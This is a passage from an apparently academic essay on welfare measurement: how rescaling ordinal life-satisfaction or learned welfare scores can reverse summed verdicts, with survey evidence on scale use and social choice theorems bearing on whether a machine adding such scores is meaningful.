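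Other economists compare the groups' medians instead of their means. The result of this comparison also stays the same under every shared rescaling, but it can rank policies differently from a comparison of totals. Suppose one policy leaves five people at 5 each, and another leaves two at 0 and three at 6. The second policy has the higher median (6 against 5) but the lower total (18 against 25). A utilitarian who switched to medians to avoid the scale problem would ignore how badly off the two people at 0 are.

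### A measure of departure from a straight line

So far a result either has a reversing function or doesn't. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measured how extreme the function has to be. They start from Kaiser and Vendrik's condition for a safe sign and define the cost of a rescaling as

*C* = (standard deviation of the steps) / (largest standard deviation the steps could have).

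The total length of the scale stays fixed. The cost is 0 when all the steps are equal and approaches 1 when a single step takes up the whole scale. On an 11-point scale, the standard deviation of the steps can be at most three times their average, so a cost of 0.20 means a standard deviation of 60% of the average. The table shows what several costs mean when each step is larger than the last by a constant factor.

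| Cost on an 11-point scale | Standard deviation of the steps, relative to the average step | Top step divided by bottom step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 32% | 2.7 |
| 0.15 | 45% | 4.2 |
| 0.20 | 60% | 7 |
| 0.63 (exponential with a steepness of 1) | 190% | 8,100 |

For each estimate, a computer finds the reversing function with the lowest cost. When the best solution doesn't call for any negative steps, the answer has a simple form. Let *m* be the average of the cut-point effects, *s* their standard deviation and *K* the number of possible answers. The minimum cost is then

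*C** = |*m*| / (*s* × √(*K* − 2)).

A result is therefore fragile when its effects vary a lot across cut-points relative to their average. For American happiness and income growth, the effects on the share of people above the two cut-points are +2.5 and −5.4 percentage points. Their average is −1.4 and their standard deviation is 3.9, so the minimum cost is about 0.36.

### How people use the scale

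The cost is informative only if we know how far people's own use of the scale departs from a straight line. In the first version of the paper, Kaiser and Lepinteur recruited 1,268 people in the United Kingdom and tried four methods:

- They told a random half of the participants to treat the life satisfaction scale as linear, so that equal steps meant equal differences in satisfaction. They then calculated how the other half's scale would have to be stretched to give the same distribution of answers. The cost was 0.105.
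- They asked people to rate how tall they were from 0 to 10, and later asked for their height in feet and inches. The average height at each rating gave a cost of 0.111.
- The same exercise with weight gave 0.151.
- They explained that people might use a scale unevenly and asked participants to show their own use of it by moving sliders. The average cost was 0.105, and 42% of people reported perfectly equal steps.

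The four estimates of the scale's unevenness are similar, but the methods differed on which steps are larger, so we have no agreed curve for correcting the scale.

The estimates rose in a 2026 revision, which added surveys in Britain and the United States. The average cost from the sliders was between 0.15 and 0.20, and the estimate based on weight was 0.235 in one survey. In the first version, leaving the sliders alone counted as reporting a linear scale, which made linearity the easiest answer. In the revision, the sliders started at random positions, and the researchers corrected for people who hadn't moved them far enough. These changes may explain part of the increase. About 36% of people still said they used equal steps, another third had costs below 0.2, and very few exceeded 0.5.

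Evidence from behaviour also suggests that the steps on satisfaction scales are roughly equal. Kaiser and Lepinteur describe earlier work by Kaiser and Oswald, who found that people's chance of changing jobs, partners or homes falls almost linearly as their reported satisfaction rises. This supports equal steps if the chance of leaving is also linear in people's actual satisfaction, which is itself an assumption about scale.

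All of this concerns the shape of an average scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur assume that everyone uses the scale in the same way, although their slider data showed differences in how people use it, which age, income and similar characteristics barely predicted. These differences may largely average out in a survey of thousands, but they won't in a choice that affects three people.

### What happened to the published results

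Kaiser and Lepinteur collected research on life satisfaction and happiness published in 30 leading economics journals between 2010 and 2025. They reproduced 72 papers for the first version of their study and 73 for the revision, which contains 28,522 coefficients. Plausible rescalings could reverse the signs of about 20% of coefficients in the first version and 25% in the revision, which used higher estimates of cost. If any increasing function is allowed, the figure is about 60% in both versions.

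Most of these coefficients were never published. About 81% are for background factors, such as age or family size, that the original researchers included only to hold them constant. The results that papers discuss are harder to reverse. Plausible rescalings reversed almost none of those that were statistically significant at the 5% level. In papers mainly about the causes of wellbeing, some function can reverse about a third of the significant main results, but 95% of those reversals require a function with a cost above 0.20.

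The strongest predictor of whether an estimate kept its sign under rescaling was its size relative to its statistical uncertainty. Estimates from natural experiments were also more likely to keep their sign than those from other designs, even at the same level of uncertainty. Happiness data are not unusually fragile. In the five leading economics journals, 41% of coefficients on wellbeing could change sign under some rescaling, compared with 56% for attitudes to risk and 58% for trust.

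Bond and Lang's objection that the top answer may include a few people who are far happier than the rest still applies to these figures, since the method gives each answer a single value. Kaiser and Lepinteur tested it by asking people to place themselves more precisely within their chosen answer, using a slider. Regressions on these placements gave nearly the same coefficients as regressions on the whole numbers. This suggests that ordinary differences within an answer have little effect on the results, but a slider with a maximum can't detect a few people whose happiness is far beyond it.

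### Significance and trade-offs

Statistical significance is less stable than sign. Of the significant results that papers discuss, 15% lose significance under some plausible rescaling and 24% under some rescaling, plausible or not. Most of these results were only just significant. About 85% of results with original p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 lose significance within the plausible range, while 95% of those with p-values below 0.001 remain significant under every increasing function. Plausible rescalings also make 30% of insignificant results significant, so researchers could choose a scale to obtain significance.

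The least stable quantity is the ratio of one effect to another. Governments use such ratios to put a price on things like unemployment, based on how much extra income would make up for it. Across nine studies, unemployment lowered life satisfaction by 0.39 standard deviations on average, and a one-unit increase in log income, which multiplies income by about 2.7, raised it by 0.16, giving a ratio of about 2.4. Plausible rescalings put the average ratio anywhere from 2 to 5, and unrestricted ones from 1 to 10. Compensating someone for unemployment would take an extra 6.4 times their income if the ratio is 2, and an extra 147 times if it is 5.

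A single large dataset gives a narrower range. Using 1.2 million American responses, Kaiser and Lepinteur calculated that it would take $226,000 a year to compensate a person with the median income for unemployment. Rescalings with a cost of up to 0.20 change this figure to between $186,000 and $312,000. No rescaling can reverse the sign of the unemployment coefficient.

For a machine that adds welfare scores, the unstable ratios between effects matter more than their stable signs. The effect of unemployment stays negative because unemployment lowers the share of people above every cut-point. But a hard moral choice usually involves a loss for one person and gains for others, so the machine has to compare the sizes of the effects. Suppose action A saves one person's job and action B multiplies three other people's incomes by 2.7. If we read the nine studies' estimates as causal effects, B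 scores 3 and A scores 2.4 on the ordinary scale. A scores higher if the ratio of the job effect to the income effect is above 3, which is well within the plausible range.

### Applying the cost to a learned scorer

The same calculation works for welfare scores, with headcount differences in place of cut-point effects. Because learned scores are continuous, we replace the steps with the slope of the rescaling function. The cost also needs adjusting, since it depends on how finely we divide the scale. The function with a cost of 0.048 at ten steps has a cost of only 0.014 at a hundred. Kaiser and Lepinteur noticed this problem and suggested varying the formula with the number of answer options. A simpler measure is the standard deviation of the slope divided by its average, which doesn't depend on the number of steps. On an 11-point scale this ratio is three times the cost, so the plausible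 range of 0.15 to 0.20 becomes 0.45 to 0.60.

The mildest reversal then equals the average headcount difference across the range of scores, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. For Maya, Noor and Omar on a scale from 0 to 10, under A one more person reaches each threshold between 6 and 9, and one fewer reaches each threshold between 2 and 4. The headcounts are equal elsewhere. The average difference is (3 − 2)/10 = 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.7, so the mildest reversal is 0.14. It makes each point between 2 and 4 worth about 1.22 and each point between 6 and 9 worth about 0.82.

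| Choice | Raw totals | Mildest reversal | Equivalent cost on an 11-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (2, 5, 9) over B (4, 5, 6) | 16 to 15 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| D (3, 4, 9) over E (2, 5, 8) | 16 to 15 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| F (2, 9, 9) over G (3, 4, 5) | 20 to 12 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

None of the three winners rank-dominates, so the sorting check gives the same result for all three. But the verdicts differ in how uneven the scale must be to reverse them. Reversing the verdict for F requires the step from 2 to 3 to be worth 13 times as much as each step between 5 and 9, while a slight unevenness in the middle of the scale is enough to reverse the verdict for D over E.

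The range has to be chosen in advance, for example as the lowest and highest scores in a large reference set, because extending it beyond the scores in use makes reversals look milder. On a scale from 0 to 20, the first row's 0.14 becomes 0.10. If the formula gives a negative slope anywhere, the program has to set that slope to zero and solve again, which raises the cost. Kaiser and Lepinteur's revised version includes an algorithm for this.

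### Which rescalings are plausible for a learned scorer

We can't apply the surveys' range of 0.45 to 0.60 directly to a network trained on pairwise rankings. The range describes people who choose from a row of evenly spaced numbers, which encourages them to use equal steps. Pairwise rankings don't encourage equal steps, and the network's scale depends partly on when training stops. In the earlier example with a holiday, a sunny walk, a missed bus and a broken wrist, the scores after ten training steps are a rescaling of the scores after two. If we plot one set against the other and join the points with straight lines, the slope varies by 0.44 relative to its average, so stopping at a different time distorted the scale about as much as a survey cost of 0.15.

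Developers could adapt the height method to measure directly how much the training procedure bends a scale. They could collect pairwise judgments about something with known units, such as which of two described people is taller or which of two journeys takes longer, train a scorer on them in the same way as for welfare, and plot its scores against the true centimetres or minutes. The result would carry over to welfare only if people find differences in welfare about as easy to judge as differences in height or time, so it would be better to test several quantities, some harder to judge than others.

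Developers could also adapt the linear prompt. They would ask a new group of people to rate some of the scenarios from 0 to 10, treating equal steps as equal differences in welfare. They would then fit an increasing curve from the model's scores to the average ratings to estimate how the scores distort welfare itself. Like Kaiser and Lepinteur, they would have to assume that people can follow the instruction.

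Retraining the model with different seeds, stopping times and loss functions would provide a lower bound on how distorted the scale could be. Each retrained model gives a curve relative to the original, and a verdict that reverses within the spread of those curves is unreliable whatever the true scale is. The spread isn't an upper bound, because all the models may share the same distortion.

Researchers should repeat these measurements for different groups of people. If the curves for two groups differ, a single shared rescaling does not cover the plausible cases. The program would then have to rescale each group's scores with its own curve and search for the mildest pair of curves that reverses the verdict.

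## What a reversal shows: an arbitrary scale, a moral disagreement or a missing measurement

If welfare has only an order, a verdict that reverses under a plausible rescaling is arbitrary, because someone who had used another scale would have picked the other action. But if gains in welfare have real sizes, the reversal may only show that nobody has measured those sizes. Two people can also agree on every score and still disagree about the action because they have different views about fairness.

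### The same information, the same ranking

The best argument for calling a verdict arbitrary when it reverses under rescaling is based on information invariance, a principle that Amartya Sen, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, and Kevin Roberts developed in social choice theory. It is stated in terms of Sen's social welfare functional, which *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) defines as a rule that takes everyone's scores for every option and ranks the options. If only the order of the scores is meaningful, both within and between people, the rule must give the same ranking after any order-preserving rescaling applied equally to everyone's scores.

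The sum breaks this requirement, as the reversal for Ana and Ben shows (1 and 9 under action A, 4 and 5 under action B). Very few rules do satisfy it. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, restates a theorem of 1977 by d'Aspremont and Gevers that adds three conditions:

- Strong Pareto: an option is better if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who has which score.
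- Separability: people who score the same under both options do not affect the ranking.

Only two rules satisfy all of this. Leximin favours the option whose worst-off person does better, and breaks ties by looking at the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on. Leximax does the same starting from the best-off person.

The proof for two people starts with choices like Ana and Ben's, in which one option contains both the lowest and the highest of four different scores. An increasing function can turn any four scores into any other four in the same order, so the rule must treat all such choices alike. It can't rank the two options as tied. If (1, 9) tied with (4, 5), then (1, 10) would tie with (4, 5) too, because raising 9 to 10 preserves the order. So (1, 9) would tie with (1, 10), which contradicts Strong Pareto. The rule must therefore always rank the narrower pair higher, as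 leximin does, or always rank the wider pair higher, as leximax does.

Leximin and leximax are both unattractive because under each rule the smallest gain to one person outweighs any loss to the other. Leximin gives this priority to Maya, as long as she is the worst off, and leximax gives it to Omar.

This theorem concerns general rules, but a single verdict reached by adding scores still survives rescaling if the winner rank-dominates. Strong Pareto and Anonymity are then enough to rank the winner higher, so leximin and leximax agree with the sum. A verdict that passes the rescaling test is therefore well supported, but that is not evidence for utilitarianism over its rivals.

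Suppose the scores carry more information, so that differences are comparable between people but levels are not. Adding a different constant to each person's scores then loses no information. D'Aspremont and Gevers also proved that the sum is the only rule that satisfies Strong Pareto, Anonymity and the invariance requirement in this case. To compare (7, 3) with (5, 5), we can subtract 5 from every score, which leaves (2, −2) against (0, 0). Swapping the two people gives (−2, 2) against (0, 0), and Anonymity requires the same result. Adding 2 to the first person's scores and subtracting 2 from the second's then gives (0, 0) against (2, −2). This reverses the earlier comparison, so neither option can be better. Options with equal totals therefore tie, and by Strong Pareto an option with a higher total is better.

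Nebel finds this proof less persuasive. If levels are incomparable, he points out, it makes no sense to assign Ben's level to Ana, so Anonymity has to become the claim that equally large gains count equally, whoever receives them. Together with Strong Pareto, this claim implies utilitarianism without any invariance condition, so someone who doubts utilitarianism has little reason to accept the claim.

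### New units or new facts

Sen noticed a weakness in the invariance principle in 1977. If everyone's score doubles, either everyone has more welfare or someone has halved the unit of measurement. The ranking should stay the same if only the unit changed, but it might reasonably change if everyone's welfare really increased.

Morreau and Weymark (2016) give an example of this in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, in which two people's welfare is their life expectancy. One policy gives them 40 and 70 years, and another gives them 50 each. The government chooses the policy with the larger total if everyone can expect at least 25 years under both policies. Otherwise, it chooses the policy that is better for the worst-off person. Here it chooses the first policy, by 110 years to 100. If every life expectancy halves, the first policy gives 20 and 35 years and the second gives 25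 each. The first policy now leaves one person below 25 years, so the government chooses the second.

We can also record the halved lives in half-years, which brings back the original numbers, 40 and 70 against 50 and 50. If the rule depends only on the numbers, we have to choose the same policy as before, even though people now live half as long. Morreau and Weymark avoid this by letting the rule depend on the scale as well, so that the minimum is 25 in years and 50 in half-years. Invariance then requires only that we translate the rule whenever we translate the numbers, and it doesn't limit which rule we start with.

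On this view, if logarithms are just another way to write Ana's and Ben's scores, a machine that added the scores must now exponentiate the logarithms before adding them, so the verdict can't change. The rescaling test adds the logarithms directly, so it compares two different rules. Which rule adds up welfare depends on what the numbers mean. Morreau and Weymark give every scale an interpretation, much as a marking guide states what earns an A, but a scorer trained on pairwise rankings has no such interpretation. Their argument therefore shows that a sum of scores could be meaningful, but not that the sum of this scorer's outputs is.

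### Whether there is a fact to be ignorant of

Nebel goes further and removes the numbers. He describes welfare directly, through comparisons between people's levels or gains, and asks which moral rules we can state in those terms. Even if all we have is a shared order of welfare levels, we can state more rules than leximin and leximax. One of his rules ranks outcomes first by how many people are above a particular welfare level, then uses leximin to break ties. This rule violates the invariance condition but requires only the order. Similarly, a collector can insist on minerals above a certain hardness without knowing how much harder one mineral is than another.

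A machine could follow this rule if somebody described the level in words, such as "a life without daily pain", and the machine scored that description along with the people affected. The level would then move with the other scores, so no shared rescaling could change the count.

Nebel considers a world in which each person's welfare levels can be ranked but have no other structure. He calls it grotesque to choose a numerical scale for each person in that world and add the resulting numbers, and compares this to ranking objects by adding their mass in grams to their height in inches. In such a world, a machine that adds learned scores does the same thing, and a reversal results from the arbitrary choice of scales.

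If gains and losses in welfare have real sizes, taking logarithms is more than a change of units, because it can change which of them is larger. On the raw scale, Ana's gain from 1 to 4 is smaller than Ben's loss from 9 to 5, but on the log scale it is more than twice as large. At most one of these comparisons is correct. The reversal shows that the choice between the actions depends on which one it is, and the machine doesn't have that information.

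Adding welfare scores does not always give total welfare because, as Nebel points out, a scale can represent equal gains by equal ratios instead of equal differences. On such a scale, going from 1 to 2 is as large a gain as going from 4 to 8, and a utilitarian should multiply the scores. The strengths in the older form of the Bradley-Terry model are on this kind of scale, if they measure welfare at all. If taking their logarithms before summing reverses a verdict, the reversal corrects the mistake of adding the raw strengths.

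If nobody could ever tell which scale is right, that would be a weak reason to conclude that there is no fact about it. Nebel rejects a similar argument about changes that preserve every comparison, such as everyone being better off by the same amount. He observes that we can't prove an evil demon isn't faking the world around us, but we don't conclude that a faked world and a real one are the same. The argument is even weaker for a bent scale, which people could in principle detect by comparing gains directly or stating how much each one matters.

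If the sizes of welfare differences don't exist, collecting more data on them is pointless and the machine should stop adding welfare scores. If they do exist, a reversal shows what to measure next. For Ana and Ben, that is whether the step from 1 to 4 is a larger change in welfare than the step from 5 to 9.

Until someone measures it, the machine could weight each candidate scale by its probability. Suppose the raw scale has a 60% probability and the log scale 40%. A leads by 1 on the raw scale and B leads by 0.80 on the log scale, but these leads are in different units. If we match the scales on the step from 1 to 2, B's lead becomes 1.15, and A wins on the weighted average (0.60 to 0.46). If we match them on the distance from 1 to 9, B's lead becomes 2.91, and B wins (1.16 to 0.60). The outcome here depends on which two reference points someone chooses.

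### When the curve is a moral view

All of this assumes that the machine should add up welfare, but prioritarians think it should add up something else. Nebel defines prioritarianism as accepting Strong Pareto, Anonymity and Separability, along with the Pigou-Dalton principle, which says that moving some welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement as long as the first person remains at least as well off as the second. Under action A, moving 2 points from Ben to Ana would take Ana from 1 to 3 and Ben from 9 to 7. A prioritarian would consider this change an improvement, while a utilitarian would be indifferent to it.

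Summing any strictly concave function of welfare across people, such as the logarithm, gives a prioritarian rule. Replacing A with B lowers Ben's score by 4 points and raises Ana's by 3. A utilitarian and a prioritarian can agree on all four scores and still disagree about whether the change is worth losing a point of total welfare. In that case, a reversal under the logarithm reflects a moral disagreement that better measurement of welfare won't settle.

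This reading is open only to people who already have a scale. One prioritarian rule that Nebel discusses, named after Kolm and Pollak, adds

−*e*^(−*w*/*λ*)

for each person, where *w* is the person's welfare and *λ* is a fixed amount of welfare that determines how strongly the rule favours the worse off. For Ana and Ben, the rule picks B if *λ* is below about 15.6 points and A if it is above.

Since *λ* is an amount of welfare and not a bare number, a change of units changes both *w* and *λ* and doesn't affect the verdict. A real change in welfare can change the verdict. In Nebel's example, one outcome gives everyone a welfare of *λ*, while another gives half the people *λ*/2 and the other half 2*λ*. The rule ranks the equal outcome higher. If everyone's welfare halves, it ranks the unequal one higher, because the curve is closer to a straight line at lower welfare levels and the higher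 average counts for more. Someone who has only an arbitrary score can't state this view or use it to disagree with a utilitarian.

We also cannot tell from the verdicts whether the curve is part of the scale or part of the moral rule. Suppose an adviser always recommends the action with the highest sum of log *s*, where *s* is a positive learned score. The table gives three explanations for these recommendations.

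| How welfare depends on the score | The adviser's moral rule | Amount added for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare is *s* | Add log(welfare), which favours the worse off | log *s* |
| Welfare is log *s* | Add welfare, which favours nobody | log *s* |
| Welfare is −1/*s* | Add −log(−welfare), which favours the better off | log *s* |

The three advisers make the same recommendation in every case, so no record of their choices could distinguish them. D’Aspremont and Gevers find the same ambiguity in economists' treatment of income. A rule that adds concave functions of income is averse to inequality, and how averse depends on how concave the functions are. They call the degree of concavity a value judgment on which thoroughly rational observers can totally disagree.

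### Learning the rule from decisions

It would be convenient to learn the moral rule from people who already make such decisions. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, show how to do this when everyone's utilities are known. They assume that the decision-maker ranks actions by a weighted power mean,

(*w*₁*u*₁^*p* + … + *w*_*d* *u*_*d*^*p*)^(1/*p*),

where the *u*s are the utilities of *d* people and the *w*s are their weights. The exponent *p* expresses the attitude to inequality. With equal weights, *p* = 1 gives the same ranking as the sum, *p* = 0 the same ranking as the product, and *p* = −∞ considers only the worst-off person.

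The number of past choices between pairs of actions needed to learn the exponent *p* grows only as log *d*, where *d* is the number of people, if the weights are known, and as *d* log *d* if they must be learned too. Pardeshi and colleagues tested their method on simulated decisions, using the utilities of 18 people involved in an American food-donation charity. With a noisy welfare value for each action and a true exponent of 2.72, the estimates approached the truth as the noise fell and the number of examples rose. With only noisy comparisons and a true exponent of −1.62, the estimates varied more. The researchers suggest that changing a negative exponent barely affects how well the model fits, which would make it hard to distinguish strong from very strong priority for the worse off.

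More fundamentally, the learned exponent depends on the scale of the utilities. If we square every utility and halve the exponent, the ranking of actions stays the same. Someone who chooses B for Ana and Ben must therefore have an exponent below about 0.74 on the original scale, but below about 0.37 on the squared one. If we exponentiate the utilities instead, a decision-maker who always maximized the original sum appears to maximize the product. The same decisions then seem to reflect priority for the worse off rather than utilitarianism.

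The charity's utilities came from models that other researchers had trained on pairwise comparisons, and Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are not completely accurate. Their method can still help imitate a decision-maker, since prediction requires only the combined curve, but we need separate evidence about the scale to read *p* as a moral attitude.

In *Cardinality versus Ordinality: A Suggested Compromise* (2006), the economist Michael Mandler proposes a compromise that requires less evidence than a cardinal scale. He describes a person by a set of utility functions instead of a single one. If we know only the order of someone's preferences, the set contains every increasing transformation of a utility function, and if we have a cardinal scale, it contains only the affine ones. His compromise is the set of concave functions, which lies between the two. It assumes that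 each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before, but not how much less, and he argues that this is enough to justify the core policies of utilitarianism.

Suppose two people who share a utility function have incomes of $10,000 and $20,000. Every strictly concave function gives a higher total if they have $15,000 each. But if the transfer wastes $2,000 and leaves them with $14,000 each, the ranking depends on the function. The sum of logarithms is higher for the original incomes, because 10 × 20 is more than 14 × 14, while the sum of negative reciprocals is higher for the equal incomes. The compromise supports redistribution but doesn't settle how much waste to accept.

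Mandler's functions are concave in goods that have their own units, such as dollars. A learned welfare score has no units of its own, so requiring a function to be concave in it means little unless the score is already a good scale. A machine can use the compromise where an action changes people's incomes and little else, but not for Ana and Ben, whose learned scores already include everything that affects them.

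### Gambles as a measuring instrument

People's attitudes to risk offer another way to separate the curvature of the scale from the curvature of the moral rule. Suppose Ana wants to maximize her expected welfare and can choose between a certain score of 4 and a gamble with equal chances of 1 and 9. If her welfare equals her score, she takes the gamble, which averages 5. If her welfare is the logarithm of her score, she refuses it, because the gamble then has the same expected welfare as a certain score of 3.

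In 1955, John Harsanyi based an argument for utilitarianism on preferences between gambles. He assumed that each person's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that society's preferences do too, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. These assumptions imply that society must rank gambles by a weighted sum of individuals' expected utilities.

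The argument rules out nonlinear rescaling. Suppose the scores are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so Ana is indifferent between a certain 5 and an even chance of 1 or 9. If the choice doesn't affect Ben, nobody prefers either option, so society must be indifferent too. But a rule that adds the logarithms of the scores ranks the certain 5 higher, because log 5 is greater than log 3, the average of log 1 and log 9. Any other nonlinear function would violate the same requirement for some gamble.

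Sen objected that this argument doesn't show that the utilities measure welfare, an objection John Weymark later developed. The utilities are only numbers whose averages match Ana's choices between gambles. Her welfare might be the square of her utility. The certain option would then give her a welfare of 25 and the gamble an average of 41, so her indifference between them would mean that she is willing to give up a lot of expected welfare for safety. Society would still add utilities, as Harsanyi proved, but these would be the square roots of people's welfare, so the rule would be prioritarian.

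The dispute is about whether it makes sense to be cautious about welfare, as opposed to money or years of life. If a sensible person always maximizes expected welfare, Harsanyi's utilities measure welfare, up to each person's unit and zero. If caution about welfare is reasonable, choices between gambles reflect both welfare and caution, and we again have two curves that choices can't separate. Nebel agrees with Weymark that the additive representation is arbitrary, but concludes nearly the opposite, that utilitarians don't need it because their view concerns combining amounts of welfare, not adding particular numbers. This defends the theory but doesn't help a programmer who has to choose which numbers to add.

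### A unit that everyone shares

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for the scale outside the people being compared. They define a unit as a way of changing the state of society by an adjustable amount *t*. A group's utilities are comparable if one such unit works for everybody, which means that

*u*(state after adding *t* units) = *u*(state) + *t*

for every person and every starting point. Giving everyone an extra year of life, for instance, raises each person's years by one wherever they start, so years of life have a common unit.

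The unit for the logarithm of years is a proportional increase, not an extra year. Lengthening any life by 10% adds the same amount to its logarithm, whereas an extra year adds 0.69 when going from 1 to 2 years and only 0.41 when going from 2 to 3. Both years and their logarithms are therefore comparable in Caradonna and Raines's sense, yet if Ana's and Ben's scores are years, adding the years favours A and adding their logarithms favours B.

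If Ana's and Ben's lives can get longer or shorter independently of each other, Caradonna and Raines's definition of comparability also allows any smooth increasing rescaling of their years, even a different one for each person. Caradonna and Raines prove that, for smooth utilities that meet a regularity condition, a common unit exists exactly when, in every state, some small change would raise everyone's utility at the same rate. Such a change always exists here, whichever smooth increasing functions we apply. For the square root, it is any change that adds equally to the square root of each person's years.

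The requirement is more restrictive when many people have preferences about the same few things. If two people have identical preferences about the state of society, and one's utility is the logarithm of the other's, no unit can fit both. If in some state no change would benefit everyone, the group has no common unit. Caradonna and Raines also prove that the only rescalings that always preserve comparability multiply everyone's utility by the same positive number and add a constant that may differ from person to person. These are also the rescalings that never change how a sum of utilities ranks the options. A planner who accepts Strong Pareto, Anonymity and Arrow's requirement to ignore irrelevant options, and who relies only on the comparisons that the unit supports, must add the utilities.

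Their most specific result covers lotteries over a fixed set of money prizes, in a large and varied enough society where everyone prefers more money. One possible unit is a fixed shift of probability from the worst prize to the best. Expected utilities are then comparable between people, and adding them gives a version of Harsanyi's sum in which everyone's utility has the same range. Another possible unit is a fixed multiplication of each person's expected gain over the worst prize. The logarithms of those gains are then comparable, and adding them ranks lotteries by the product of the gains. The only other possibilities combine the two kinds of unit.

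This partly answers Sen and Weymark. Expected utilities and their logarithms each have a common unit, which most other transformations lack, so the choice of scale is narrower than it first appears. But these two scales disagree about Ana and Ben. Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing between units requires further economic or moral considerations, and they do not claim that comparable utilities reflect what people feel.

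Checking for a common unit can still show that a scale is bad. In one of their examples, three households differ in how much they like two goods, and the third household has twice the income of either of the others. The government can raise the same revenue by taxing either good. A standard method measures each household's welfare by the money it would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is now. Summed over the households, the loss is 1.55 from taxing the first good and 1.31 from taxing the second, so the government should tax the second. Taking the logarithm of each household's amount changes the losses to 0.65 and 0.88, so it should tax the first. Although the amounts are all in dollars at the same prices, only their logarithms have a common unit, which is a proportional increase in everything a household consumes. By this standard, the reversal counts against the original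 scale.
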